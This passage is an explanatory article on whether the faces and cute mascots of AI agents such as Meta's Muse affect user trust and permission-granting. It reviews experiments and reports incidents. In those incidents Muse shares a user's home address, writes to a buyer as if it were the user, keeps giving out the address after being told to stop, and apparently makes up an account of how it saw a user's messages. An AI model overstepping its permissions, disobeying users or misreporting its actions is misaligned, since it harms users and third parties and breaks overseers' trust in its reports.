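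Both sets of results concern intentions only. The participants in the dental experiments had no new implant to look after, and nobody checked whether the Chinese participants booked a scan.

### What people do

*Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars Under Conflicting Guidance* (de Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a mixed-reality experiment that recorded what participants did. The 21 participants had three minutes to switch off a device that flashed, vibrated and beeped. They wore headsets that added two virtual figures to their view of the real room, and these figures gave them instructions. Both figures were likenesses of the same actor, but one was a computer-modelled character and the other was a three-dimensional recording. At three points the figures contradicted each other, for example by telling the participant to remove different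 cables. Either set of instructions would have worked.

In the 19 usable recordings, participants did not consistently prefer one figure. Many switched between the two or tried to obey both. In 65% of the contradictory steps, participants followed the first instruction they heard. Their ratings of trust in the two figures did not differ detectably.

The experiment was so small that it could reliably detect only a large effect, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. Both figures were also realistic people, so the result is little evidence of how a furry mascot compares with a text box. The finding about timing is more useful. If people under pressure tend to do whatever they hear first, an agent that asks for permission at a busy moment may benefit more from the timing of its request than from its appearance.

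There is more behavioural evidence on whether people rely on software as much as on other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which an artificial agent and a human partner performed equally well. On average, people were about as willing to take risks on an agent or depend on it under uncertainty as they were with a person, and the statistical support for this was strong. People also reported similar trust in both, but those results varied widely and the evidence for similarity was less clear.

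Zhou and colleagues found that appearance did affect how much people liked their partner. Participants liked agents less than humans when the two looked different, but the gap was no longer significant when their appearances matched. Reliance, on average, barely depended on whether the partner was a human or an agent. It would therefore be somewhat surprising if giving a program a face changed reliance a great deal, since replacing the program with a human did not. But an average difference near zero can result from opposite effects in different tasks, and few people in these studies were deciding whether to give software access to their inbox.

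### When trust and action come apart

The critics' argument assumes that trust leads to action. Ischen and colleagues tested a version of this over 15 weekdays. Their 242 participants in the Netherlands received daily recipe suggestions from a text-only virtual assistant. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a brand of lemonade to go with the meal, and participants rated their trust in the assistant, their opinion of the brand and how likely they were to consider buying it.

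At each of these points, people who trusted the assistant more were also more likely to say they would buy the lemonade, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.55. But when Ischen and colleagues followed changes within the same person, a rise in trust did not predict a later rise in purchase intention. It did predict a better opinion of the brand, but only between days 10 and 15. The correlations may partly reflect some people's tendency to give favourable answers about both assistants and lemonade. Purchase intention is also self-reported, so whether trust leads to actual purchases remains untested.

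In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people chatted with either an optimistic or a pessimistic agent that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. People who talked to the optimistic agent trusted it more and found it more competent and benevolent, but they did not donate significantly more. Out of a virtual €10, they gave an average of €5.42, compared with €4.82 after talking to the pessimistic agent.

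*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 360 people, varied the agent's wording in more ways. People again trusted the pessimistic agents less, but this time they tended to give them more money, whereas in the first experiment they had tended to give them less. One plausible reason is that gloomy talk about suffering animals makes people think less of the messenger but feel more urgency about the cause. An agent can evidently get people to act without winning their trust, so a company that measured only trust could miss some of its agent's influence.

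Yazan and colleagues found a similar separation in a task closer to everyday advice. They gave 407 people in the UK a story about a fictional city planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. Participants then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before deciding again. The assistant used the same arguments throughout, but the researchers varied whether it was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant's work and hobbies.

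Between 54% and 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed that share, and neither changed trust. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. The decision had no consequences and no right answer, and no group reconsidered the budget without the assistant, so some people may have changed their minds just because the researchers asked twice. But only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget later approved it, which suggests that the assistant's arguments had considerable influence.

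Trust in an AI agent's competence seems to predict people's actions better than other kinds of trust do. In the flood experiment, trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people followed it, but emotional trust did not. In the first charity experiment, each extra point of perceived competence was associated with €1.10 more in donations, while benevolence and general trust made no significant difference once competence was taken into account. However, when Baake, Schmitt and Metag compared cartoon-like and realistic science presenters, realism raised perceived benevolence about twice as much as perceived expertise. Appearance may therefore have its largest effect on a kind of trust that is relatively weakly connected to action.

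The same connection may not hold for permissions, so it offers limited reassurance. Following advice about a flood budget depends mainly on whether the adviser knows the subject, while giving an agent access to private messages depends at least as much on whether the agent and the company behind it will use them properly. Benevolence and integrity could count for more in that decision, which none of these experiments tested.

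### The face compared with the words

A sceptic can reasonably object that an agent's appearance matters little compared with what it says, and most of the evidence so far supports this. In the earlier meta-analysis by Xu, Chen and You, trust correlated about twice as strongly with language as with humanlike appearance. Yazan and colleagues found that more than half of the people who had sided with the experts no longer did so after a conversation with a text-only assistant. They also cite a study of 77,000 people in which information-dense arguments made AI more persuasive but personalisation did not.

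The financial experiment also supports the objection, though less decisively than Reani and colleagues suggest. They describe tone as the main influence on how human the adviser seemed, but wording had an effect of 0.29 points and the photograph 0.20, a difference well within the margin of error. The combinations provide stronger evidence. An adviser with a photograph, a human name and mechanical wording seemed no more human than one with a computer picture and a code for a name. Friendly wording raised the first adviser's score by 0.65 points. A human face may therefore do little to make an adviser seem human if the wording does not fit it.

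In the first charity experiment, some participants saw an image of polar bears in happy or distressing conditions before the conversation. People who saw no image gave the most, and those who saw the distressing one gave the least. An emotional picture can evidently backfire, but the images did not show the agent, so this result provides no evidence about the effect of a mascot.

The objection is weaker for permission requests than for arguments. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, people weigh arguments when an issue matters to them and otherwise rely on surface cues, such as whether the source is likeable. Participants in most of these experiments were told to focus on one message. Someone seeing an agent's tenth request of the day may barely look at it, and a request to send an email contains little argument to weigh. The agent's face could matter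 more in those conditions than the experiments suggest, but so could the colour of the button or the order of the options.

Even a small average effect could also change many people's decisions. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which the financial experiment would probably have missed, would raise an approval rate of 50% to about 54%. If seven million users, roughly the number of Muse downloads, each faced one such decision, about 280,000 decisions would change. The same arithmetic applies to wording, which probably has a larger effect than appearance. A company that could run only one experiment should test the text of its permission requests, and a regulator that examined mascots but ignored tone would probably miss most of the influence.

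### Do looks reveal reliability?

The third premise has some direct support. In the dental experiments, every speaker gave the same instructions, so worse advice cannot explain the animated avatar's lower score. De Souza Cardoso and colleagues also cite a study in which people largely agreed about which avatars looked trustworthy, but their ratings did not match how the people behind the avatars behaved.

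Researchers kept the advice identical, so their results show that looks can change judgement independently of reliability. They do not show that appearance and reliability are unrelated among products on sale. A company that can afford a polished character might also be able to afford careful engineering, so polish could be a rough guide to quality. That inference was probably safer when a convincing animated figure required a studio. Benadof and colleagues made their nearly photorealistic speaker with a commercial video generator, and anyone selling a poorly engineered agent can do the same.

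The more serious gap is that none of these appearance experiments mixed good advice with bad and counted how much of each people accepted. If a face makes people accept more of both, it prevents some mistakes and causes others. Whether it does harm overall depends on how many mistakes it prevents and causes, and how serious they are.

### When a friendly face helps and when it harms

In this invented example, an agent makes 1,000 permission requests, 50 of which its users should refuse. The company tests a plain version and one with a friendly face.

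| | Plain version | Friendly face |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests approved (out of 50) | 10 | 25 |
| Good requests refused (out of 950) | 95 | 50 |
| Total mistakes | 105 | 75 |

The face reduces total errors by 30, since it causes 15 more wrong approvals but prevents 45 needless refusals. Suppose a needless refusal costs $5 because the user has to do the job by hand. The face then saves $225, or $15 for each extra wrong approval, so it does net harm only if a wrong approval costs more than $15 on average.

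If the requests concern calendar entries and fixing a wrong approval costs $2, the extra wrong approvals cost $30 and users are $195 better off with the face. Users are $7,275 worse off with it if the requests concern sending files to people outside a company and each wrong approval costs $500, because the extra ones then cost $7,500. The average cost of a mistake matters more than the typical cost. If 14 of the 15 extra mistakes cost $1 each and the other costs $1,000, the average is about $68, so the face does harm even though most of the mistakes are trivial.

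The threshold also depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose users respond to the face as before, approving half of the bad requests and refusing about 5% of the good ones. If 5 requests in 1,000 are bad, the face does net harm only when a wrong approval costs more than about $157. If 200 in 1,000 are bad, that threshold falls to about $3. The same face can therefore benefit users of a reliable agent and harm users of an unreliable one, and users can't tell from the face which agent they have.

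A face could produce these numbers by making users more lenient, so that they approve more requests of every kind, or less attentive, so that they are worse at telling good requests from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate these two effects. It assumes that good and bad requests each produce a range of impressions and that users approve any request whose impression passes a threshold. If those ranges follow bell curves of equal width, greater leniency alone would have raised the wrong approvals from 10 to about 15, and the other 10 would come from users being worse at telling the requests apart.

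A company could offset leniency by prompting users to be more cautious, although they would then refuse some requests needlessly again. Poorer discrimination is worse, because changing how cautious users are overall would not restore their ability to spot a bad request.

A friendly face may therefore be worth having when an agent suggests dinner times and a liability when it asks to make a payment.

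## Cute characters and permission to act

Meta and OpenAI gave their agents cute faces, but hardly any of the experiments on human likeness tested cuteness. Baake, Schmitt and Metag's stylised presenters and the animated speaker in the dental experiments were cartoon adults. They did slightly worse than realistic figures, but that is no reason to expect people to be wary of a furry creature with rosy cheeks.

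### What cuteness signals

Jolly has a big head, large eyes and a chubby body. Il Post's *Non fatevi intenerire da queste mascotte pucciose* (2026) points out that people associate these features with small children, and that the features arouse affection and protectiveness in adults. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz described this response in the 1940s and called the set of features the baby schema. Pixar's characters and Labubu dolls have them too.

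A humanlike face encourages users to judge an agent as they would a person, including on competence. A baby-like face mostly suggests that the agent is harmless. Cuteness therefore probably makes an agent seem better intentioned, and may even make it seem less competent, since people don't expect babies to be capable. If so, users might check a cute agent's work more carefully but worry less about what it can see. This is only a prediction, but it would matter for permissions, because people deciding whether to give an agent access to their inbox have to consider the harm it might do as well as its skill.

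Cute characters also avoid most of the eeriness of almost human figures. A furry egg, for example, has no realistic skin to clash with its huge eyes. A company that wants its agent to have a face therefore has a fairly ordinary reason to choose a cute one. Meta executive Mona Sarantakos, quoted in Il Post, said that once the team began having long exchanges with Muse, talking to a logo or a corporate entity felt strange.

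Sessa summarises a less innocent account of cuteness from the philosopher Simon May's *The Power of Cute*. May thinks people find things cute when they seem small, harmless and helpless, and that this apparent vulnerability disarms people. Because a cute thing seems powerless, people don't recognise its influence as control, which makes it better at enticing and steering them. This account fits AI agents uncomfortably well because a cute agent that can send email and spend money is, unlike a plush toy, less harmless than it looks. But May's book is a philosophical interpretation and doesn't show how many users a mascot disarms or what they then agree to.

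### Cuteness as a dark pattern

A dark pattern is an interface design, such as a pre-ticked consent box, that steers users towards choices they would not make if they understood them. In *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots* (2019), Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that a cute robot encourages its owner to favour short-term pleasures over long-term decisions, takes away some of the owner's conscious control, and arouses feelings in order to collect data about them. Someone who would hesitate to put a networked camera in the living room might welcome a cute robot that contains one.

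Researchers can test the effect of a pre-ticked box by unticking it and counting how many people still consent. They could test cuteness in a similar way, by giving the same device a plain body, keeping everything else the same and comparing how much people disclose. If the amount didn't change, the robot's cuteness would not be steering people's choices about data.

According to Sessa, a 2024 study at the University of Oslo compared 50 people's reactions to three robots: PLEO, a toy dinosaur; Pepper, a humanoid with a childlike look; and TIAGo, which looks mechanical. People saw PLEO, the cutest, as the most respectful of privacy. The researchers suggested that cuteness might work as a dark pattern by getting people to lower their defences.

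Fifty people are enough to detect a fairly large difference between two robots. Using only three robots is a bigger problem, because they differ in size, shape, movement and purpose as well as in cuteness. Even if cuteness were unrelated to perceived privacy, the cutest robot would rank first for privacy one time in three. Testing 5,000 people with the same three robots would not fix this.

The participants may also have been right. Pepper has cameras and microphones and can connect to the internet, and it is reasonable to guess that a toy dinosaur collects less. Showing that cuteness misled people would have required robots that collected the same data. The study also measured what people thought of the robots, not what they told the robots. It supports the premise that looks change judgement and makes the dark pattern argument worth testing, but it does not show whether people would hand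 over more data to a cute robot.

According to bdnews24.com's *Cute AI mascots* (2026), a 2024 study in the *Journal of Research in Interactive Marketing* found that a baby-like and whimsical appearance made users more attached to AI agents and made the agents seem more trustworthy. The study encouraged marketers to use cuteness in AI branding. This is some evidence that the effect is commercially attractive, but attachment and perceived trustworthiness are judgements rather than permission to act.

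No published experiment appears to have varied the cuteness of an AI agent that can act for its users and then recorded what they disclosed to it or allowed it to do. The closest evidence is an anecdote about Victoria Song, a journalist at The Verge who distrusts Meta and had long avoided sharing details about her health with AI. Based on what it had read in her email, her Muse agent turned its avatar into a cat-shaped loaf of bread. Song gave in and began to share more. She called the ease with which Jolly wins sympathy "sinister".

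Song's account, which Il Post retells, is useful because it describes a real disclosure by someone with reasons to be careful. But she also had a journalist's reason to share more, since she wanted to see how the agent's advice would change. The new avatar was personal as well as cute, so it may have won her over by showing that the agent had noticed something about her. She had also given Muse access to her email, presumably the larger decision, before the cat appeared.

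### How Muse asks for permission

Muse's permission system works in roughly four steps:

1. The user connects a service and chooses whether Muse can only read from it or can also write to it. Axios reports that a permission can be as narrow as one task, one transaction or a set period of time.
2. Muse proposes an action. The Sentinel, Meta's gatekeeper program, allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.
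3. If the request reaches the user, they can approve it once or, in at least some cases, grant a standing permission.
4. After a standing permission, Muse can take further actions of that kind without asking again.

The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi lists money transfers, online purchases and emails among the high-risk actions that the Sentinel halts. Lower-risk tasks can go ahead once the user has authorised them. Meta has a good reason for this. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve requests by reflex. A seller who got 40 enquiries about a keyboard could face 40 approval requests, and would probably have stopped reading them by the thirtieth.

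The drawback is that one early decision covers many later actions, so a user who misunderstands it may not get another chance to notice the mistake. Meta did publish a detailed explanation of the system, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which is meant to give users a sense of how much they can trust the agent. But the article takes about 20 minutes to read, while a user facing a request sees a couple of buttons.

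### Matt Robb's address

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, misunderstood one of those buttons. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, gives the fullest account. In late September, Robb asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and entered his address as the pickup location. Muse let him choose between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", thinking Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer.

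Muse agreed on a price with a buyer called Usman and sent him the address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside. Muse, writing as Robb from Robb's account, replied that he was there too. Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent him an apology, still writing as Robb.

A user who sees "Allow Always" learns how long the permission lasts but not what it covers. By choosing it, Robb let Muse answer every future Marketplace message using the information he had provided. In practice this included bargaining, accepting low offers, arranging a meeting and giving out his address. Someone who agrees to automatic replies could easily be thinking only of messages confirming that the keyboard is still for sale. Meta's system can apparently handle much narrower permissions, but Robb described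 being shown only two options.

The address created a second problem. Robb had entered it to set up the listing, and he approved automatic replies separately. Neither step looks dangerous alone, but together they let a stranger find out where he lived. The rules for high-risk actions didn't help, because a Marketplace reply is neither a purchase nor an email. The same permission can cover sending "Yes, it's available" and sending a home address, although the address is far more sensitive.

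*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that it was unclear when the story broke whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. Muse told Robb that it had wrongly treated his two separate approvals as permission to share the address and had never asked for his consent. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta's AI division, replied that whenever the company had investigated similar reports, it had found that Muse followed the user's instructions and properly sought approval. Meta also told Robb that it would make the choice clearer.

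Singleton's reply and Robb's complaint can both be true. Muse probably acted within the permission the system had recorded but beyond what Robb thought he had allowed. Muse's confession is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of what caused it.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test whether it had stopped. "And it literally gave my address out to five people," he said. This is harder for Meta to explain as a misunderstanding. The standing permission may still have been on and overridden the instruction, but most people would expect an assistant to obey a direct order not to share their address, whatever they had selected a few days before.

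### Jason Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., believed he had refused Muse access to Apple's Messages app on his Mac, but it asked him about a conversation there. According to The Verge, quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), Muse claimed that it had seen only notification previews and had not read his texts, but it had no good answer when Aten asked how it was receiving the previews. Meta disputed his account and said that the connection to Messages was optional. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, denied that Muse had read the messages without consent.

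The software developer Manton Reece tested whether it could have. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to another Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's protective sandbox, and trying to open the Messages database. The operating system blocked the attempt, as it does unless the user has granted a permission called Full Disk Access. He then tried to get in by controlling a second app that might already have this access, but that produced another prompt, which Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse had made up its explanation about notifications, but that Meta was probably right about the access.

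If so, Aten may have granted access without realising it. Full Disk Access covers messages and mail as well as ordinary files. A user could turn it on to let Muse work with documents, refuse the Messages connection inside Muse, and reasonably believe that their messages were private. Nobody has shown that this happened to Aten, and Reece thinks it would be very hard to reconstruct what happened.

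### Did the mascot play any part?

Robb had seen Muse's plush avatar on Instagram before he decided to try the agent, according to Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). The character may have helped bring him to the app. But he reviews technology for a living and said he went into it "like a guinea pig", so he would quite likely have tried Muse without an avatar too.

His mistake on the permission screen can be explained without the mascot. He wrongly believed that Muse would ask again before accepting an offer, and nothing in "Allow Always" corrected him. Someone could have made the same mistake if the agent had appeared as a grey square. The mascot is an even weaker explanation for Aten's case. Apple designs the Mac's permission prompts, so they look the same whatever the agent looks like. Aten also thought he had said no, and a mascot that lowered his guard should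 have made him more willing to say yes.

Unclear permissions explain both incidents better than appearance does, but appearance may still have contributed. When a screen doesn't make clear what a permission covers, users have to guess, and an agent that looks harmless may encourage an optimistic guess. A button labelled "Share my address and accept offers without asking me" would leave much less room for Jolly's appearance to affect the user's choice. An experiment could test this by pairing a cute or plain face with a vague or explicit label. If the cute face increased approvals only under the vague label, rewriting the label would solve most of the problem without removing Jolly.

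Other risks don't depend on a user's decision that a face could influence. Tsai also quotes a report that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in Muse's Mac app. A program already running on the computer could redirect the user's dictation to an attacker and steal the token that gives access to the user's Muse account. Another risk is Meta's own access to the agents, each of which runs on a private virtual computer in Meta's cloud. Meta's policies forbid the company to look inside, but SiliconANGLE reports that Singleton acknowledged it technically could. Meta plans a version that would prevent this.

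Usman never dealt with Jolly. He saw only Robb's name and thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, who had assumed that Meta would mark the messages as coming from Muse. In this incident, Usman, who was waiting outside the building, was misled because the agent had no visible appearance. A furry face beside each message would have shown him that he was talking to an AI agent.

### The critics' case

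Scholars of digital technologies argue in an article carried by Samoa News that cuteness lowers scepticism, which makes people more likely to grant broad permissions and less likely to read the fine print. They contrast agents with Hello Kitty and Tamagotchis, which encouraged attachment but could not read their owners' messages or use their accounts. Jathan Sadowski of Monash University thinks Jolly is meant to lower people's guard, so that they see a nice little helper and forget the permanent connection to a surveillance company's servers. Bell (2026) warns in *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* that an agent's harmless look is no excuse for being irresponsible with data.

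These critics are right that the stakes are higher than with a toy, and the mechanism they describe is plausible. But the scholars cite Robb's case as an example of too much trust, and it is much better evidence about permission screens than about cuteness.

Other objections to Muse would apply even without its mascot. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that many people wonder whether the product is another way for Meta to gather personal data. EPIC also worries that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which Muse does not have. If that is right, a plain text box labelled "your personal agent" could mislead people too. *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, says that agents in general may behave unexpectedly after a user has given them access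 to a lot of personal data.

### Anxiety, cartoons and payment cards

One reply to the critics is that cute characters make an unfamiliar technology less frightening. They probably do, and this helps people who would otherwise be too afraid to try a useful product. But some of the anxiety is justified. Veronica Rivera, who studies cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like giving someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys. A mascot that makes people equally calm about giving an agent access to restaurant bookings and to private messages doesn't help them decide which to allow. Apple has taken the opposite approach with its new Siri, which its chief executive, John Ternus, said was "not designed to be your friend". The new Siri is greyer and resists long conversations.

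A second reply is that adults know Jolly is a cartoon, but people also know that film characters are invented and still care what happens to them. Song, too, knew what the cat-shaped loaf was. *Cute AI mascots* describes work by Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter, who found that people tend to relate to AI agents as they do to fictional characters, which can make unreliable agents seem convincing and friendly. The reply works better as a point about reputation, because users also know which company drew the cartoon. The commentator M.G. Siegler, whom Tsai quotes, said the most common response to his writing about Muse was some version of "I will never trust Meta with my data." A mascot has to overcome that distrust before it can make users too trusting.

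The third reply relies on surveys. In the Vogue Business survey, 72% of respondents would not share their card details with an agent, and Forkast reports that 75% of users are uncomfortable with agents handling their money. These figures suggest that most people are still cautious, but many others could be exposed. If the other 28% in the Vogue Business survey were willing to share their card details and Muse's users resembled the respondents, about two million of its seven million downloads would belong to people willing to do so. The share could well be higher, since people who install an agent are presumably less wary than others.

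Questions about cards also measure caution in an area where Muse already offers some of its best protection, through one-time card numbers. Connecting an existing card account is riskier because the agent can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that users can later withdraw access, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. The same is true of a private message or an address. Robb would have to move to get a new address, which is harder than having a bank replace a stolen card.

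## Faces that signal gender, ethnicity, profession or kinship

Unlike Jolly, which looks like nobody in particular, an avatar that looks like a doctor or the user's own son evokes beliefs the user already has about doctors or sons. On a person, a white coat is fairly good evidence of medical training, since doctors study for years and an impostor risks prosecution. A designer can put the same coat on an avatar in seconds, regardless of how well the software handles medical questions, and so suggest a social standing that the system doesn't have.

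A company can give its AI agent any face it likes, including facial features that people can't change at will. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) studied such features in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*. When players had only a face to go on, they entrusted 42% more money to partners who looked trustworthy. The difference fell to 6% when players also had information about the partner's past behaviour. This drop suggests that a face matters most before users have seen any of an agent's work, which is often when they decide whether to connect their inbox to it.

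### Lab coats and professional clothes

In *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, Ozono, Schindler and colleagues created 12 avatars, one for each combination of three ethnicities (Asian, white and Arab), two genders and two outfits (a lab coat or a white T-shirt). Participants looked at pictures of each avatar and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to accept its health advice. The paper's summary gives 67 participants, but the results cover 66: 28 Russians, 15 Japanese, 12 Egyptians and 11 Germans.

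Each of the four nationalities rated the six avatars in lab coats above all the others. If clothing made no difference, the chance of this happening in any one nationality would be about one in 900. The paper reports much smaller probabilities, such as roughly one in eight million for the Germans. The test that Ozono and colleagues used can't give a probability that small with only eleven people, so they seem to have counted each person's several ratings as if they came from different people. The coats probably did help, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

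The coat may have worked partly by making the avatars look older. Russian participants guessed that the same Asian man was 24 in a coat and 19 in a T-shirt, and people from all four countries said they trusted older-looking avatars more. Participants also saw all 12 avatars, which made the clothing easy to notice, whereas someone using a health app would normally see one. The avatars in the pictures gave no advice. In a separate experiment, Ozono and colleagues showed 102 people videos of avatars recommending eating vegetables before other foods, but every avatar wore a T-shirt.

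*Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues, 2025) tested avatars in a setting closer to real use. In the study, 47 people in Germany filled in a health questionnaire while six avatars took turns reading out the questions. Two avatars were doctors in medical clothing, two wore casual clothes, one was a goth and one was a beaver. Participants rated the doctors' competence at 3.94 and 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the casually dressed man. When they chose one avatar for the job, 28 people picked a doctor, 14 picked someone in casual clothes, two picked the beaver and nobody picked the goth. The doctors also had "Dr." in their names, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the clothes from that of the title.

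The beaver was the most similar of the six to a furry mascot such as Jolly, and it got the lowest ratings overall. An animal character evidently doesn't always appeal to people when the subject is their health, though a different beaver design might have been rated higher.

Professional clothes help only in some situations. In three experiments with 1,070 people, Liu, Zhao and Mao found that professional clothes increased consumers' trust in an AI avatar and their intention to buy, but casual clothes worked better when people saw the relationship as communal, more like a friendship than a business deal. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar and found that the hospital uniform contributed least to trust, while the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most. This fits the pattern in the trust games, where looks mattered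 less once people had better information to judge by.

A chatbot that wrote "I am a doctor" would be lying, and an avatar in a lab coat can leave users with much the same belief without any false sentence. The coat roughly indicates where the advice came from if doctors wrote and checked the answers, but not on a general chatbot. Some people seem to sense the difference, since Wang, Wu and Ni's participants held an avatar of an oncologist less responsible for his message than the oncologist himself.

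### Gender and ethnicity

The effects of gender and ethnicity vary more than the effect of a coat. In Ozono and colleagues' study, only Japanese participants gave their highest ratings to an avatar of their own ethnicity, the Asian woman in a coat. Germans and Egyptians preferred the Asian man, whom they described as serious and sincere, and Russians preferred the Arab man.

These favourites are weak evidence of what whole countries prefer. Each combination of ethnicity and gender had only one face, and the Arab man had a beard that made him look older than the others, so Russians may have preferred him for the beard. There were only 11 Germans and 12 Egyptians, three of them women, so a few different participants could also have changed the favourite.

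Ashrafi and colleagues found no overall effect of an avatar's gender, but they concluded that professional clothing raised the man's perceived competence more than the woman's, and attributed this to gender stereotypes. The man may also have gained more because he started lower. He scored below the woman when both were dressed casually, and their scores did not differ significantly when both were dressed as doctors. The female doctor seemed less warm than the casually dressed woman, which fits the stereotype that professional women are cold, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

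*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 215 people took part in a simulated job interview with a photorealistic AI avatar. The avatar was a Black or white man or woman, and the researchers varied whether its race and gender matched the participant's. After about three minutes of questions, participants rated how much they trusted the avatar. It then rejected every participant with the same message.

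Matching the interviewer's race to the participant's made no detectable difference to trust, which averaged about 5.5 out of 7 in every group. It did affect how people explained the rejection. On a five-point scale of how far their ethnicity had influenced their treatment, participants averaged 2.19 with an interviewer of another race and 1.82 with one of their own race, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Both averages were on the "disagree" side of the scale. The rejection was automatic, so the avatar's looks changed people's suspicions but not how the system treated them. This supports the argument's third premise, that changes in judgement do not track how an agent behaves.

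More surprisingly, people who shared only their race or only their gender with the avatar thought the outcome less fair (about 2.6 out of 5) than people who shared both or neither (about 2.9). Lau and colleagues say this challenges theories in which people simply favour their own group. It may, but they tested many outcomes and this result was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), so another team should replicate it before anyone bases a theory on it. Lau and colleagues also measured trust before the rejection, so a mismatch could still reduce trust afterwards.

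An avatar's gender can matter in one task and not in another. In the dental experiments, women favoured the male avatar. *The Interplay of Gender and Anthropomorphism in AI Avatar Design* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of gender on trust when people in Hong Kong did financial tasks with an AI assistant. But the study had only 14 participants, seven with a male avatar and seven with a female one. A comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is twice what researchers usually call large. It has less than a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, the size of Lau and colleagues' result.

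Chen and colleagues advise caution about the numbers but still conclude that gender has minimal impact in professional settings. Their interviews are more informative. Most participants said gender made little difference, but a few associated male avatars with authority on investments, and several found female ones familiar because many bank assistants in Hong Kong are women. These comments show that the stereotypes exist but not whether customers would act on them.

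### Persuasion and stereotypes

A face that fits a stereotype might persuade users, and it might strengthen the stereotype. These are separate concerns. Suppose a bank gives its investment agents men's faces and its customer service agents women's faces. The faces might not affect whether customers follow the agents' advice, but customers would still see the same division of labour every time they open the app, which could strengthen the stereotype. A lab coat could make people follow bad advice without changing what they think of women or of any ethnic group.

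To measure persuasion, researchers can change the agent's face and compare what users do. To measure the effect on stereotypes, they would have to find out what users think of real women or real Asian people after weeks with such an agent. The experiments on avatars asked for opinions of the avatars, so they show that existing stereotypes affect how people see an avatar, but not that avatars make stereotypes stronger. Avatars could even weaken stereotypes. Ozono and colleagues cite research in which people who experienced darker-skinned avatars showed less implicit bias for up to a week, although that may depend on the avatar representing the user.

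Ordinary product testing could still reproduce stereotypes without anyone intending it. Some of the German and Egyptian participants said male doctors were more convincing. A company that tested several faces and used whichever did best in each country might choose male doctors for Germany and Egypt and a "soft", approachable woman for Japan. Ozono and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend designs that challenge such biases, which may mean accepting a slightly less persuasive avatar.

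### Faces that resemble the user

In 2002 the psychologist Lisa DeBruine tested whether people trust faces that look like their own. Participants played a game in which they had to decide whether to trust another player to share money fairly. The other players' pictures were made by blending participants' photographs with unfamiliar faces. McMaster Daily News' *Facing the truth* reports that participants trusted players who resembled them more than two-thirds of the time, but trusted unfamiliar faces only half the time. Blends made from other participants' faces had no such effect, so blending alone did not make a face look trustworthy. Blends made from the faces of celebrities such as Ben Affleck had no such effect either, which suggests that familiarity wasn't the reason.

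*Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to politics. The researchers used the faces of more than 1,000 American voters to alter pictures of candidates so that they subtly resembled the people who would see them. They compared the effect of this resemblance with the effects of party, policy, gender and familiarity. Across three studies in separate elections, they concluded that voters base their choices partly on facial similarity.

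Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* calls the effect of resemblance moderate and notes that party and policy mattered more. In the study of George W. Bush and John Kerry, resemblance seemed to influence only independents and weak partisans. It also appeared to help only candidates whom voters didn't know well.

Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) are more sceptical in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*. They point out that only one of the voting experiments found a general effect of resemblance, while the others found effects under particular conditions that did not replicate reliably. They also object that many of DeBruine's experiments made people choose the most trustworthy among versions of one face that differed only in whom they resembled, which left them little except the resemblance to base their choice on.

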